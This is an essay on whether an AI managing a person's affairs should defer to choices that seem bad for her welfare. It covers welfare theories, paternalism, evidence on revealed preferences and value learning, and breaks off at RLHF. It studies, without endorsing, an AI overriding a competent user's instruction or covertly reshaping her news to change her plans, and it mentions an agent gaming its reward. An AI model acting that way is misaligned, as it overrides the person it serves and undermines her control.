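# Should an AI that aims at good outcomes respect human choices that are a poor guide to welfare?

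## The question and the ideas it depends on

Respecting a person's choice means letting it settle what happens, even when one thinks the person has chosen badly. Doctors, parents, banks and legislators all face cases where this is hard, and philosophers and economists have argued about them since at least the nineteenth century. The same problem arises for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on people's behalf and whose designers want it to bring about good outcomes. The system may estimate what would benefit someone and then find that the person has asked for something else.

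Suppose a woman has put an AI in charge of her savings. She tells it to sell everything and send her the cash because she is going to open a bicycle workshop. The AI expects her to be better off if the money stays invested, since what it has learned about her and about small workshops suggests that she will end up poorer and more worried than she is now. She is a competent adult, she has heard the AI's estimate, the money is hers alone, and nobody else depends on it. Should the AI send the cash?

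People who answer quickly, in either direction, tend to confuse three questions. The first is whether her choice is evidence of what is good for her. She may know things the AI does not, such as how much she dislikes her present job, in which case her instruction should change the AI's estimate. The second is whether choosing is itself good for her. Even if the AI is right about the workshop, a life she directs might be better for her than a more comfortable one somebody else arranged. The third is whether she has the authority to decide even if her choice is poor evidence and making it does her no good.

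A yes to any of these favours sending the money, but the reasons differ in what can weaken or outweigh them. If her choice matters only as evidence, the case for respecting it weakens as the AI gets better at predicting how her life will go. If choosing is good for her, a large enough loss could outweigh that good. Neither better prediction nor a bigger loss affects a claim of authority in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, a person who claims authority over some part of her life holds that nobody may exercise power over her there unless she authorises it. The philosopher Richard Arneson makes a similar distinction in *Paternalism* (1998), separating the practical argument that a policy of interfering with people for their own good does more harm than good in the long run from the argument that such interference violates a right, whatever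 its results.

### What welfare is, and how a choice can miss it

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. The word covers only what is good for someone in itself. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses wealth as its example of a good that is valuable only as a means, so even an accurate forecast of the woman's bank balance would not be enough to forecast her welfare. What else the AI would need to know depends on what welfare consists in, and philosophers disagree about that. Most of them follow Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984, quoted in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*) in sorting the answers into three families: theories about happiness, theories about the fulfilment of desire, and theories that list certain things as good or bad for people.

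*Hedonism* is the view that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, a choice relies on a prediction of experience, which can be wrong. The woman may expect contented afternoons at the workbench but end up dealing with unpaid invoices. Her choice can also be mistaken when her prediction is correct. Suppose she knows that she would enjoy life more if she kept her job, but opens the workshop anyway because she wants to build something. A hedonist has to conclude that she has chosen less welfare. Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment uses this kind of choice as an objection to hedonism. The machine would give a person whatever experiences she valued most, without her knowing that they were unreal, and many people would still refuse to plug in. If hedonism is true, they are refusing what is best for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*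 presents this as a weighty objection but warns against dismissing hedonism because of it, since a hedonist can reply that people who value real achievement for its own sake probably get more pleasure than people who pursue pleasure directly.

*Desire theories* link welfare more closely to choice. In the simplest of them, a person is better off to the extent that her current desires are fulfilled, so a choice goes wrong mainly when she has the facts wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of someone who wants to drink what is in a glass, thinking it is beer, when it is acid. The encyclopedia's entry on well-being describes the absurd results of this simple theory and the attempts to fix them. In one case, a furious adolescent holds a gun to his own head to spite his mother. Pulling the trigger would satisfy his present desire but would plainly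 not be good for him, so the theory has to count desires over a whole life. Parfit's example of a drug shows the problem with adding them all up. The drug gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which a free supply then satisfies. Taking it would produce many satisfied desires, but that seems no reason to start. Giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life solves this problem, but not the case of an orphan monk, raised in a monastery, who chooses to stay because he has no conception of life outside as a cook or a gardener.

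Cases like the monk's lead to the informed-desire theory, on which the best life for a person is the one she would desire if she knew all the relevant non-evaluative facts. The woman's position is roughly the reverse of the monk's, because she cannot picture the life she is choosing. On this theory she can be badly mistaken about what is good for her, but only through ignorance or faulty thinking. If a person is fully informed and in her right mind, the life she wants is the best one for her, even if she is a brilliant mathematician who wants to spend her days counting blades of grass, as in John Rawls's example.

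The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being points out that giving someone what she *would* want, but does not want, satisfies no desire. An AI that keeps her money invested because a better-informed version of her would want it to must therefore find a desire she already has that the investment serves, perhaps for a secure old age. Otherwise it is relying on a theory of well-being other than the desire theory.

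An *objective list theory* holds that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people in a way that does not reduce to enjoying or wanting them. Such theories leave the most room for mistaken choices, because the woman can have all the facts, want the workshop wholeheartedly, enjoy it, and still have given up something that was better for her. Critics call this élitist. Some list theorists answer with a hybrid, in which the items on the list benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. Others put autonomy on the list, so making her own choices is itself part of what makes her life go well.

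According to all three families of theory, people can choose against their own welfare. Hedonists and list theorists think even a clear-headed, well-informed person can do so, while informed-desire theorists come close to denying this.

A choice can also lower someone's welfare without being a mistake. People who give blood or donate money may know that they are making a small sacrifice. If the woman were cashing out her savings to pay for her brother's operation, it would be odd to read her instruction as a claim about what is good for her.

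### Three kinds of preference

Economists had a practical reason to tie welfare to choice. People's purchases are easier to observe and measure than their pleasure and pain. A *revealed preference* is the ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices. A *stated preference* is what she reports when asked. An *informed preference* is what she would want if she were well informed and reasoned without error.

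The woman's own history shows how these can conflict. Suppose she left her savings for eight years in whatever fund the provider had picked. Treated as a choice, that reveals a preference for the provider's fund, though perhaps she never looked at it. She once ticked "cautious" on a questionnaire, but this morning she gave an instruction that no cautious investor would give. Both the questionnaire answer and the instruction are words, but only the instruction counts here as a choice, because it moves the money. None of these three facts settles what she would want if she knew how workshops like hers usually fare.

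In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) draw a related distinction between revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of what a person did, and "normative preferences", which represent the person's actual interests. They use savings and investment decisions to show how the two can differ, and they treat reported and informed preferences as two of several approaches to identifying normative preferences.

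Informed preferences are an appealing guide for an AI that aims to help people without imposing its own values. But unlike revealed and stated preferences, nobody can observe them. The AI can see what the woman did and read what she wrote, but it can only estimate what she would want under ideal conditions. If it acts on that estimate against her instruction, it is following its own judgement.

### Autonomy and paternalism

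Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own judgement. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) credits Joel Feinberg with distinguishing four meanings of the word: the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express a person's sovereignty over herself. The ideal matters little here, but the other three meanings matter because a person can have one without another. For example, a woman who is fully capable of governing herself may fail to do so on a particular day because a franchise salesman has been pressuring her for a month. Whether she then loses the right to decide is a separate question.

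Autonomy also differs from freedom. Freedom is usually understood as the ability to act, while autonomy depends on whether the motives a person acts on are her own. An AI that blocks the transfer takes away some of her freedom. If it instead spent a year quietly arranging her news and reminders until she lost interest in bicycles, she would still be free to do anything she liked, but her autonomy would be damaged more than if the AI had blocked the transfer.

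Philosophers who treat autonomy as a basic status think the right to it requires only a level of competence that most adults have. A record of poor investments does not disqualify anyone. These philosophers deliberately keep the requirement low because equal political standing and protection against unchecked interference both depend on meeting it.

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: an act or omission interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it happens without her consent, and the one who interferes does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good. Omissions matter here because an AI can frustrate an instruction by doing nothing. *Internal and External Paternalism* widens the definition to include interference with someone's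 decision-making as well as her action. Under that definition, the AI would act paternalistically if it hid a cheap lease from the woman to avoid encouraging her.

The interference is *soft* if the choice is uninformed or involuntary, and *hard* if it is neither. In the standard illustration, from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and no one can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he does. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to keep holding him even if he knows. The AI's interference is soft if it delays the sale because the woman seems not to know about a tax charge, and hard if it still refuses to sell when she knows about the charge and has confirmed the order.

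To be informed, the woman has to know the relevant facts, but she does not have to draw the AI's conclusion from them. She has heard the AI's estimate and disagrees with it. If that disagreement were enough to make her "uninformed", every hard intervention could pass as a soft one, and the distinction between them would protect nobody.

A separate distinction is between being mistaken about means and disagreeing with the AI about ends. If a person wants above all to retire early and wrongly thinks a workshop is the fastest way to do so, she is mistaken about the means, and the AI could claim to be serving her own goal by interfering. If she would rather repair bicycles than be comfortable, she and the AI disagree about ends. Weak paternalists accept interference only over means, while strong paternalists accept it over ends too.

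In this report, to *defer* is to let the person's choice settle what is done, even when one thinks another option would be better. To *override* is to act against her choice, or without asking for it, on a matter that is hers to decide. Deferring still allows arguing with her, or asking whether she is sure and then accepting her answer.

### Consequentialism without welfarism

An AI that aims at good outcomes need not limit its concern for the woman's choice to how it bears on her welfare. That limit depends on both consequentialism and welfarism, and one can accept one without the other. *Consequentialism* is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. *Welfarism* is a view about which consequences are good. Bramble, in *Welfarism*, defines it as the claim that how individuals are faring fully determines how good one possible world is relative to another.

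Classical utilitarians held both, along with several other claims, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism stresses that most of these claims are logically independent. Sen (1979) relied on that independence in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, which criticizes the other parts of utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism. A consequentialist may count freedom, knowledge, fairness or respect for rights as good in themselves. Freedom, for example, can seem valuable even when it makes people anxious or when they have no wish to do what it allows. A consequentialist who thinks so can give weight to the woman's deciding for herself while granting that she will be no better off for it.

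Welfarists who count autonomy as part of welfare have a reason to defer to people's choices, even apart from what those choices indicate about their welfare. But welfarism is not the same as giving people what they prefer, and *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (2009) argues that utilitarians should favour welfare when it diverges from people's preferences.

Valuing choice as a good still does not give the woman authority, because goods can be traded against other goods, and against more of the same good elsewhere. *Maximizing respect for others' self-regarding preferences* accepts that someone who wants to maximise autonomy should, at least in theory, be willing to push one man in front of a runaway trolley to save five, because five people would then get the futures they want. By the same reasoning, the AI could override one saver if that somehow left five others in charge of their lives. Ruling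 this out requires a *constraint*, a limit on what may be done to bring about good outcomes. Constraints do not require any special view of welfare, so a person can hold a thoroughly élitist theory of what is good for people and also hold that nobody may interfere with an adult's life on that basis.

### Choices that affect other people

The argument so far assumes that the money and the risk are the woman's own. Mill, in *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual* (1859), argued for "perfect freedom, legal and social" in conduct that affects nobody else's interests, but accepted that society has a say over other conduct. A choice's effect on people who did not make it, called an *externality*, changes the argument. If half of the savings belonged to her husband, the AI holding back his half would be no more paternalistic than a bank refusing to let her empty a stranger's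 account.

Almost any choice affects somebody, so the line needs more care. Mill argues that a man who lives extravagantly and then cannot pay his debts has wronged his creditors, and that society may hold him to account for the unpaid debt but not for the extravagance. The woman could likewise owe a lender an explanation without owing anyone an explanation for liking bicycles.

Other people's wishes about her life are a separate case. The essay on self-regarding preferences describes a young man who wants to leave a traditional community whose members all dearly want him to stay. It argues that their wishes about *his* life carry no weight, however many of them there are. If his leaving would kill them, that would count heavily, because not wanting to die is a wish about their own lives. On this view, a brother who thinks the workshop is beneath her gives the AI no reason to hold back the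 money. But if he has guaranteed her lease and could lose his house over it, he has an interest of his own at stake.

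## How choices are read as a measure of welfare, and where the reading fails

Suppose the AI knows nothing about bicycle workshops and treats the woman's instruction only as information about what would be good for her. It still has to assume that she has noticed the options she is turning down and is roughly right about what each would bring. It also has to assume that she has a settled preference among them, that her instruction follows from it, and that what she prefers is what makes her life go better. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, so a choice that looks odd from outside can have several different explanations.

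### From purchases to a ranking

Revealed preference theory began with the economist Paul Samuelson's *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938). Economists at the time explained purchases by utility, a quantity of satisfaction that nobody could observe, and Samuelson wanted to do without it. He replaced it with a condition on purchases alone, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded a second does not buy the second when she can still afford the first.

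Suppose she buys two loaves and one cheese when the same money would have bought one loaf and two cheeses. If she buys one loaf and two cheeses the next week, when she could still afford the first basket, she has broken the condition. If she never breaks it, or a slightly stronger version that covers chains of purchases, an observer can rank the baskets and describe her as always choosing the highest-ranked one she can afford.

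Samuelson's condition tests whether a person's choices are consistent, not how well her life goes, and people can be consistently wrong. Someone who always pays extra for a branded painkiller because she believes it is stronger than a chemically identical cheaper one satisfies the condition. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the theory's promise as deriving a person's preferences directly from her choices, and many methods for teaching machines human preferences rely on the same promise. To infer her welfare from those preferences, an observer also has to know something about her besides what she buys.

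### Unnoticed options and false beliefs

Passing over an option is evidence of how a person values it only if she knew it was there. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a well-known example of a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever the director displays prominently, because it catches their attention. If the director puts cake at the front in March and fruit there in April, an observer who counts what customers take will conclude that their preference changed from cake to fruit, when many of them may never have looked at the far end of the counter.

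Overlooking options is not always a failure, though. A saver who reads about four of 4,000 funds and picks a decent one may have spent her time well. But an observer cannot conclude that she rejected the 3,996 she never read about.

A person who has seen every option can still be wrong about them. *Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) gives an unusually clear example from 23,894 employees of an American firm, who chose among health plans that differed only in the premium and in how much of their medical bills the employees would pay themselves. That share includes the *deductible*, the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts to contribute. The firm had priced the plans so that nearly every one with a lower deductible was *dominated*, meaning that an otherwise identical plan with a higher deductible would leave the employee with more money however ill she became.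 Suppose an employee pays $600 more in premiums to lower her deductible by $500. She loses $600 in a healthy year and still loses $100 in the worst possible year.

Most of the employees chose dominated plans, and they overspent by an amount equal to 24% of those plans' premiums. Low-income employees chose dominated plans more often. An economist can usually explain an expensive insurance choice by supposing that the buyer fears risk or expects to be ill, but neither explanation works when a cheaper plan is better in every state of health. Bhargava and his co-authors also ran experiments with hypothetical choices, and found that the main cause was people's poor understanding of how the insurance worked, rather than the size of the menu or an informed dislike of high deductibles.

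This study measures welfare by the money people have left over, which could be wrong for particular people. For someone who could not find $1,000 in a bad month, a low deductible might provide security that annual totals do not show. The experiments make this unlikely to be the main explanation for people's choices, but do not rule it out for everyone. Still, money is about as safe a measure as any when two plans cover the same care.

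The firm was not unusual. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that the high-deductible plan financially dominates the low-deductible one at roughly half of firms across a wide range of health needs, with expected savings typically above $500 a year. Their estimate concerns the plans employers offer, so it shows how often employees could make this mistake, but not how many do.

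### Framing, defaults and habit

In other cases, showing the chooser her options and correcting her beliefs may not reveal a single preference, because there may not be one. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and asked at which of the same sums they would sell it. Either way, a student would go home with the mug or the cash. The median valuation was $3.12 among those choosing and $7.12 among those selling, probably because people mind losing a mug more than they value gaining one. It is hard to see how the difference in framing could justify doubling the price, or to say which price is mistaken.

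Defaults raise the same difficulty. The woman's eight years in the provider's fund may mostly reflect the provider's choice, since she might have been just as content to stay in a different one.

Habit can also make choices a poor guide to welfare, since a person may go on choosing something she no longer much wants. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much money each would need to deactivate their account for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They paid a randomly selected group of those who asked for less than $102 to deactivate, and compared them with the rest of those who had asked for less than that amount. Deactivation freed about an hour a day. Those paid to deactivate reported somewhat higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations on a combined index. They also used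 Facebook less after the experiment and asked for less money to give it up again.

An economist who relied only on the first set of prices would have concluded that a month without Facebook made these people worse off by the sums they asked for. Their survey answers suggest the opposite. Habit is one explanation, but they may also have misjudged what a month away would be like, which would make this another case of false belief.

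The survey measure has its own weaknesses. The participants knew they had given up Facebook and could guess what the researchers were interested in. They also ended up knowing less about the news, which is a loss if knowledge is part of welfare, but a questionnaire about mood does not measure it. Prices are also flawed, because what someone asks for or offers depends on how much money she already has. This is a serious defect when prices are used to measure need.

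Social media companies treat much smaller acts as choices. In April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed the two sets in random order and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one.

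Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological list. They rated the political tweets in that ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological list. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking keeps people on the site for longer, so time on the site was a poor guide to what users said they wanted, especially for political tweets.

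Milli and colleagues give some reasons for caution about stated preference, the benchmark here. They re-sorted each user's tweets by the user's answers about what they wanted to see, and found less hostility. But almost all of the reduction came from removing tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. A reader who gets what she asks for might be calmer but less well informed. The re-sorting used only about twenty tweets per person, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users generally, so the size of these effects elsewhere is uncertain. People can also say they want to see something that isn't good for them, just as they can give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's response that isn't good for them.

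### Adapted preferences and duty

A person can know her options, judge them correctly and have a steady preference among them, and still choose something that serves her badly. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are not worth having. People who have long been poor or subordinate may similarly stop wanting what they have no chance of getting. Their choices are then consistent and well informed, and an observer who uses those choices to measure their welfare will conclude that they need very little.

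Asking people how they are may not help, because their answers can be wrong in the same direction as their choices. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cites a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although Sen considered the widows more deprived.

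Adaptation of preferences to circumstances is also the easiest failure to allege without evidence. A woman who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has adapted her preferences in this way, and most people would say she is better off for it. To call an adaptation damaging, an observer needs some reason to think the person would benefit from what she has stopped wanting, and that reason has to come from a view about welfare, not from the adaptation alone.

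People who act from duty against their own welfare need not be making a mistake. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing about someone's torture makes a man ill, his motive for helping to stop it is *sympathy*, because stopping it also helps him. If he feels no worse but thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, his motive is *commitment*. Commitment can lead people to choose what they expect to be worse for them.

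Sen illustrates the problem with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is annoyed but, when asked, says he would have taken the small one. The second replies that the first has therefore got what he wanted. This defence works only if people never choose against their own interests, and the first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness.

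In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people to find out how often they expect to choose against their own happiness. The respondents were patients in a Denver waiting room, a national telephone sample and Cornell students. One scenario compared a job that paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours' sleep with a job that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours that left time for only six. Respondents said which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life. Across all the scenarios, they chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time.

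In every scenario that set money against something else, such as sleep or time with friends, people favoured money more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness. The biggest gaps between choices and predictions came in decisions that students had described as important in their own lives. Among students who expected one career to make them happier than the other, 35% thought they would be happier following their interests but would choose the more practical career, while only 3% did the opposite.

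The results on duty only partly fit Sen's argument. When students chose between a concert and a birthday, 15% picked the birthday though they expected the concert to make them happier, and 7% did the reverse. The pattern was reversed among Denver patients choosing between a concert and a duty: 12% picked the concert though they expected the duty to make them happier, and 7% picked the duty though they expected the concert to. Some people do choose duty over what they expect to enjoy, but at least in questionnaire answers, people seem to choose fun over the more satisfying option about as often.

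Whether these reversals show people choosing against their own welfare depends on what welfare is. Benjamin and colleagues found that a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status all helped explain choices, even after they accounted for the person's own expected happiness. A hedonist would say the student who takes the practical career has chosen a worse life. Someone who thinks purpose or control is good in itself could answer that she chose well and the happiness question was too narrow. The choices were also hypothetical, and people only predicted their happiness. Even the 83% may be too high, because people who answer both questions on one form may match their answers to seem consistent.

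### Evidence of welfare, or its definition

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, Daniel Hausman (2012) argues that preferences can still serve as evidence of welfare despite failures like these, although being better off does not consist in satisfying them. He defines a preference as a person's overall comparison of options in light of everything she thinks relevant, which can include her duties. Her preferences are good evidence of what benefits her when she has her own interests in mind and judges them well. Similarly, a doctor usually relies on a thermometer reading as evidence of a fever, but distrusts it if the patient has just drunk hot tea.

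To use preferences as evidence of welfare, economists must already know something about welfare, but they may not need a complete theory of it. Hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists can all agree that the employees gained nothing from paying extra for the same care. Economists will find it harder to do without a theory in the case of the student who gives up happiness for a career, and Hausman's view gives them less guidance there.

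Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, take nearly the opposite approach. They define welfare in terms of choice, without asking what lies behind it, and suggest that choices deserve respect because they are choices. That leaves the problem of what to do when a person's choices conflict.

Their solution begins by separating the options from what they call *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect what someone picks but that a person deciding on her behalf would not count as part of what she receives. Examples are the time of choosing and the labelling of one option as the default. One can tell the two apart by imagining that somebody else makes the decision. A red car is still red when another person picks it, so its colour is part of the option. But it would no longer be true that she chose the car in the late afternoon, so the time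 of choosing is an ancillary condition.

The analyst may then discard choices that are poor guides to welfare, for example because the person was confused or manipulated. Among the remaining choices, option A ranks above option B if the person never chooses B when A is available.

An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Infante and colleagues also discuss, suggests a small example. Workers ordered free snacks for delivery a week later, and for the same delivery time they were more likely to order something unhealthy if they ordered in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. Suppose that one worker orders as follows, with a stale cracker added to the menu:

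| On the menu | Ordered after lunch | Ordered in the late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, chocolate | Apple | Chocolate |
| Apple, cracker | Apple | Apple |
| Chocolate, cracker | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| All three | Apple | Chocolate |

She never orders the cracker when she could have the apple or the chocolate, so it ranks below both. But she sometimes chooses the apple over the chocolate and sometimes the chocolate over the apple, so neither ranks above the other and the ranking is incomplete. An analyst who thinks hunger distorts her afternoon orders will discard them and put the apple first. One who thinks people appreciate chocolate properly only when they are hungry could instead discard the orders she makes after lunch and put the chocolate first. Bernheim and Rangel discuss the same kind of dispute about choices made before and at the moment of consumption, and say that patterns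 of choice cannot settle it. They would keep both sets of choices and accept the ambiguity.

The method gives the standard answer when a person's choices are consistent, and it never ranks options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. It works poorly for people who make the same mistake every time. If an employee chooses the dominated plan every year, the method ranks that plan above the better one. An analyst can avoid that result only by discarding her choices, and this requires evidence from outside those choices, such as a test showing that she does not know what a deductible is. The widow who has stopped expecting medical care is a harder case, because she may be neither confused nor manipulated, and the analyst then has no obvious reason to discard any of her choices.

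### Is there an inner chooser to recover?

Many behavioural economists want more than an incomplete ranking. They treat some conflicting choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the person's informed preferences, an approach Infante and colleagues call *preference purification*. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

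But this often fails to pick out an answer. Giving a student all those advantages would not settle what the mug is worth to her, because she already knew everything relevant about it and no rule of reasoning determines how much weight she should give a loss. Gambles raise a similar problem. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Holding both preferences violates expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. A person could become consistent by changing either preference, and the theory gives no reason to change one rather than the other.

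According to Infante and colleagues, purification therefore depends on picturing a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has complete preferences, but the shell, which includes hunger, inattention and fear of loss, keeps it from acting on them. Nobody has described this agent's psychology or explained how it would form a preference about mugs, and economists instead assume that it is rational. Asking people how happy they are doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers also depend on what they happen to be thinking about at the time.

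The objection is meant to apply only to some cases. Infante and colleagues accept that consumers make mistakes when they buy energy on a more expensive tariff, since the product is the same and everyone would rather pay less for it. Dominated health plans seem similar. Bernheim and Rangel also avoid most of the objection, because they leave the apple and the chocolate unranked. It applies to their approach only if an analyst discards some of the choices and claims that the rest show what the person *really* wants.

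One reply, in *The econ within or the econ above*, is that a structural account of rationality can make sense of purified preferences without an inner agent. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, while structural rationality is usually understood as coherence among her attitudes. On the structural account, an economist purifies a preference by asking what would fit best with the rest of what the person thinks and wants. If the worker has been trying for months to eat less sugar, for example, that is a reason to give more weight to her order for the apple.

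This answers the charge about hidden agents, but only part of the underlying difficulty. Coherence can narrow the possibilities when a person has relevant commitments, but a student with no views about mugs could be coherent valuing one at $3.12 or at $7.12. Purification therefore seems to work in some cases and to have nothing to recover in others. Hausman's position may be similar. He supports purification for measuring welfare, though he has serious reservations about using nudges as policy. *'On the Econ within'* (2016), his critics' reply to him, acknowledges that he does not fully endorse the approach it attacks.

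### When another measure does better

Every measure of welfare has faults, so showing that choice is unreliable is not enough to justify replacing it. Suppose a person chooses between two options, one of which is better for her. Her accuracy, *p*, is the probability that she picks the better option, and *r* is the probability that a rival measure, such as a happiness forecast, correctly indicates which option is better.

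If the choice and the rival measure agree, it makes no difference which of them an observer follows. If they disagree, exactly one is right. So the difference between *r* and *p* depends entirely on the disagreements, and the rival does better if it is right in more than half of them:

*r* − *p* = (share of all cases where only the rival is right) − (share where only the choice is right).

Whether choice is the best guide to welfare therefore depends on how accurate the alternatives are. Choices that are right 90% of the time are a worse guide than a measure that is right 95% of the time, but even 55% accuracy is enough if the best alternative is right only 52% of the time. The possible gains from replacing choice are also smaller than a list of human errors might suggest. In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, choice and predicted happiness disagreed 17% of the time. Even if the predictions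 were right in 60% of those disagreements, following them instead of the choices would improve accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. In the question about interests and careers, where 38% of the students' answers conflicted, the same assumption gives a gain of 7.6 points. These figures count every mistake equally, so a measure that is usually wrong in disagreements could still be worth following if it prevented a few disasters.

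Nobody can directly observe which side is right, but the reason for a disagreement often gives some indication. In the health plan case, the choices rest on an identified misunderstanding and the objection to them rests on simple arithmetic, so we should trust the arithmetic. The Facebook experiment gives a weaker reason to prefer the survey. After a month away, people used the site less and put a lower price on it, so their later choices moved closer to the survey result. Nothing comparable is known about the students and their careers. With adapted preferences, choice and self-report may agree because they share the same fault, so their agreement is not reassuring.

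A measure that is accurate on average for a population can also be wrong about a person in it. An average rise of 0.09 standard deviations in well-being after leaving Facebook is compatible with many people having been happier on it. A policy-maker deciding for everyone can tolerate such individual errors because they partly cancel out, but an AI acting for one woman cannot. If it forecasts her happiness from what happened to other people who opened small workshops, it leaves out whatever sets her apart from them, and some of that may be why she wants to go ahead. To be a better guide to her welfare than her instruction, the forecast would have to be right more often than not about people who heard a similar warning and still wanted to open the workshop.

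## What value-learning systems infer from choices

An AI can start from what the woman herself has done and said, instead of forecasting her happiness from other people's workshops. *Value learning* is a family of methods in which an AI infers its objective from human behaviour, judgements or instructions. Designers use it partly because objectives they write by hand tend to go wrong. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent that learned to score highly in a racing game by going round in circles, without ever finishing the race.

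### From a choice to an objective

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the method closest to revealed preference theory. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted both a model of how people and animals learn and a way to give a machine an objective. An objective is more useful than a record of behaviour because the machine can apply it in situations the person never faced. For example, an AI that only imitated the woman's past behaviour would leave her money in the provider's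 fund forever.

Suppose the AI considers only two candidates for her objective. Under the *security* objective, keeping the money invested is worth 2 and cashing out is worth 0. Under the *workshop* objective, these values are reversed. The AI starts out 80% confident in security because she spent eight quiet years in the fund and ticked "cautious" on the questionnaire.

It then needs a model of how people choose. The usual one assumes that they are noisily rational, meaning that they lean towards better options but sometimes slip:

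P(option) = exp(Q/β) ÷ the sum of exp(Q/β) over all the options.

Here *Q* is how much the option is worth under a candidate objective, later consequences included, and β measures how erratic the person is. When β is close to zero she nearly always picks the option worth most to her, and when it is very large she picks almost at random. (Some researchers multiply by β instead of dividing, so that a high β means a careful chooser.)

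This morning she told the AI to sell. The AI calculates how likely that instruction was under each objective and becomes more confident in the one that made it more likely.

| | Careful chooser (β = 0.5) | Erratic chooser (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "sell" if she wants the workshop | 98.2% | 62.2% |
| Chance of "sell" if she wants security | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Confidence in the workshop objective beforehand | 20% | 20% |
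| Confidence in it afterwards | 93% | 29% |
| Expected worth of selling, and of holding | 1.86 and 0.14 | 0.58 and 1.42 |

The AI sells if it assumes she is a careful chooser and holds if it assumes she is an erratic one, although her history and her words are the same in both columns. An erratic chooser would have to give the instruction on three independent occasions to raise the AI's confidence in the workshop objective above 50%, and then only to 53%.

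What the system infers therefore depends heavily on β, which nobody observes directly. Designers may fix it in advance or estimate it together with the objective. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses different settings for a person's initial demonstrations and for later ones that target something the robot has misunderstood, on the assumption that people attend to different things in each. The settings were tuned with simulated feedback.

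A larger problem is that the formula treats errors as random, so that they cancel out over many choices. The employees who bought dominated health plans did not err at random. If one of them renews such a plan for ten years, an AI that treats her errors as random and counts each renewal as separate evidence multiplies the odds that she simply likes low deductibles by about 148, so more data makes it more confident in the wrong answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a noisy-choice model can rationalise any behaviour that gives every action some chance of being chosen. The model will therefore always return a reward function, but that function need not be the one the person acts on if she does not choose in the way the model assumes.

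### Comparisons between answers

Developers of language models mostly apply the same idea to comparisons. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people called annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score, *r*, that predicts their picks:

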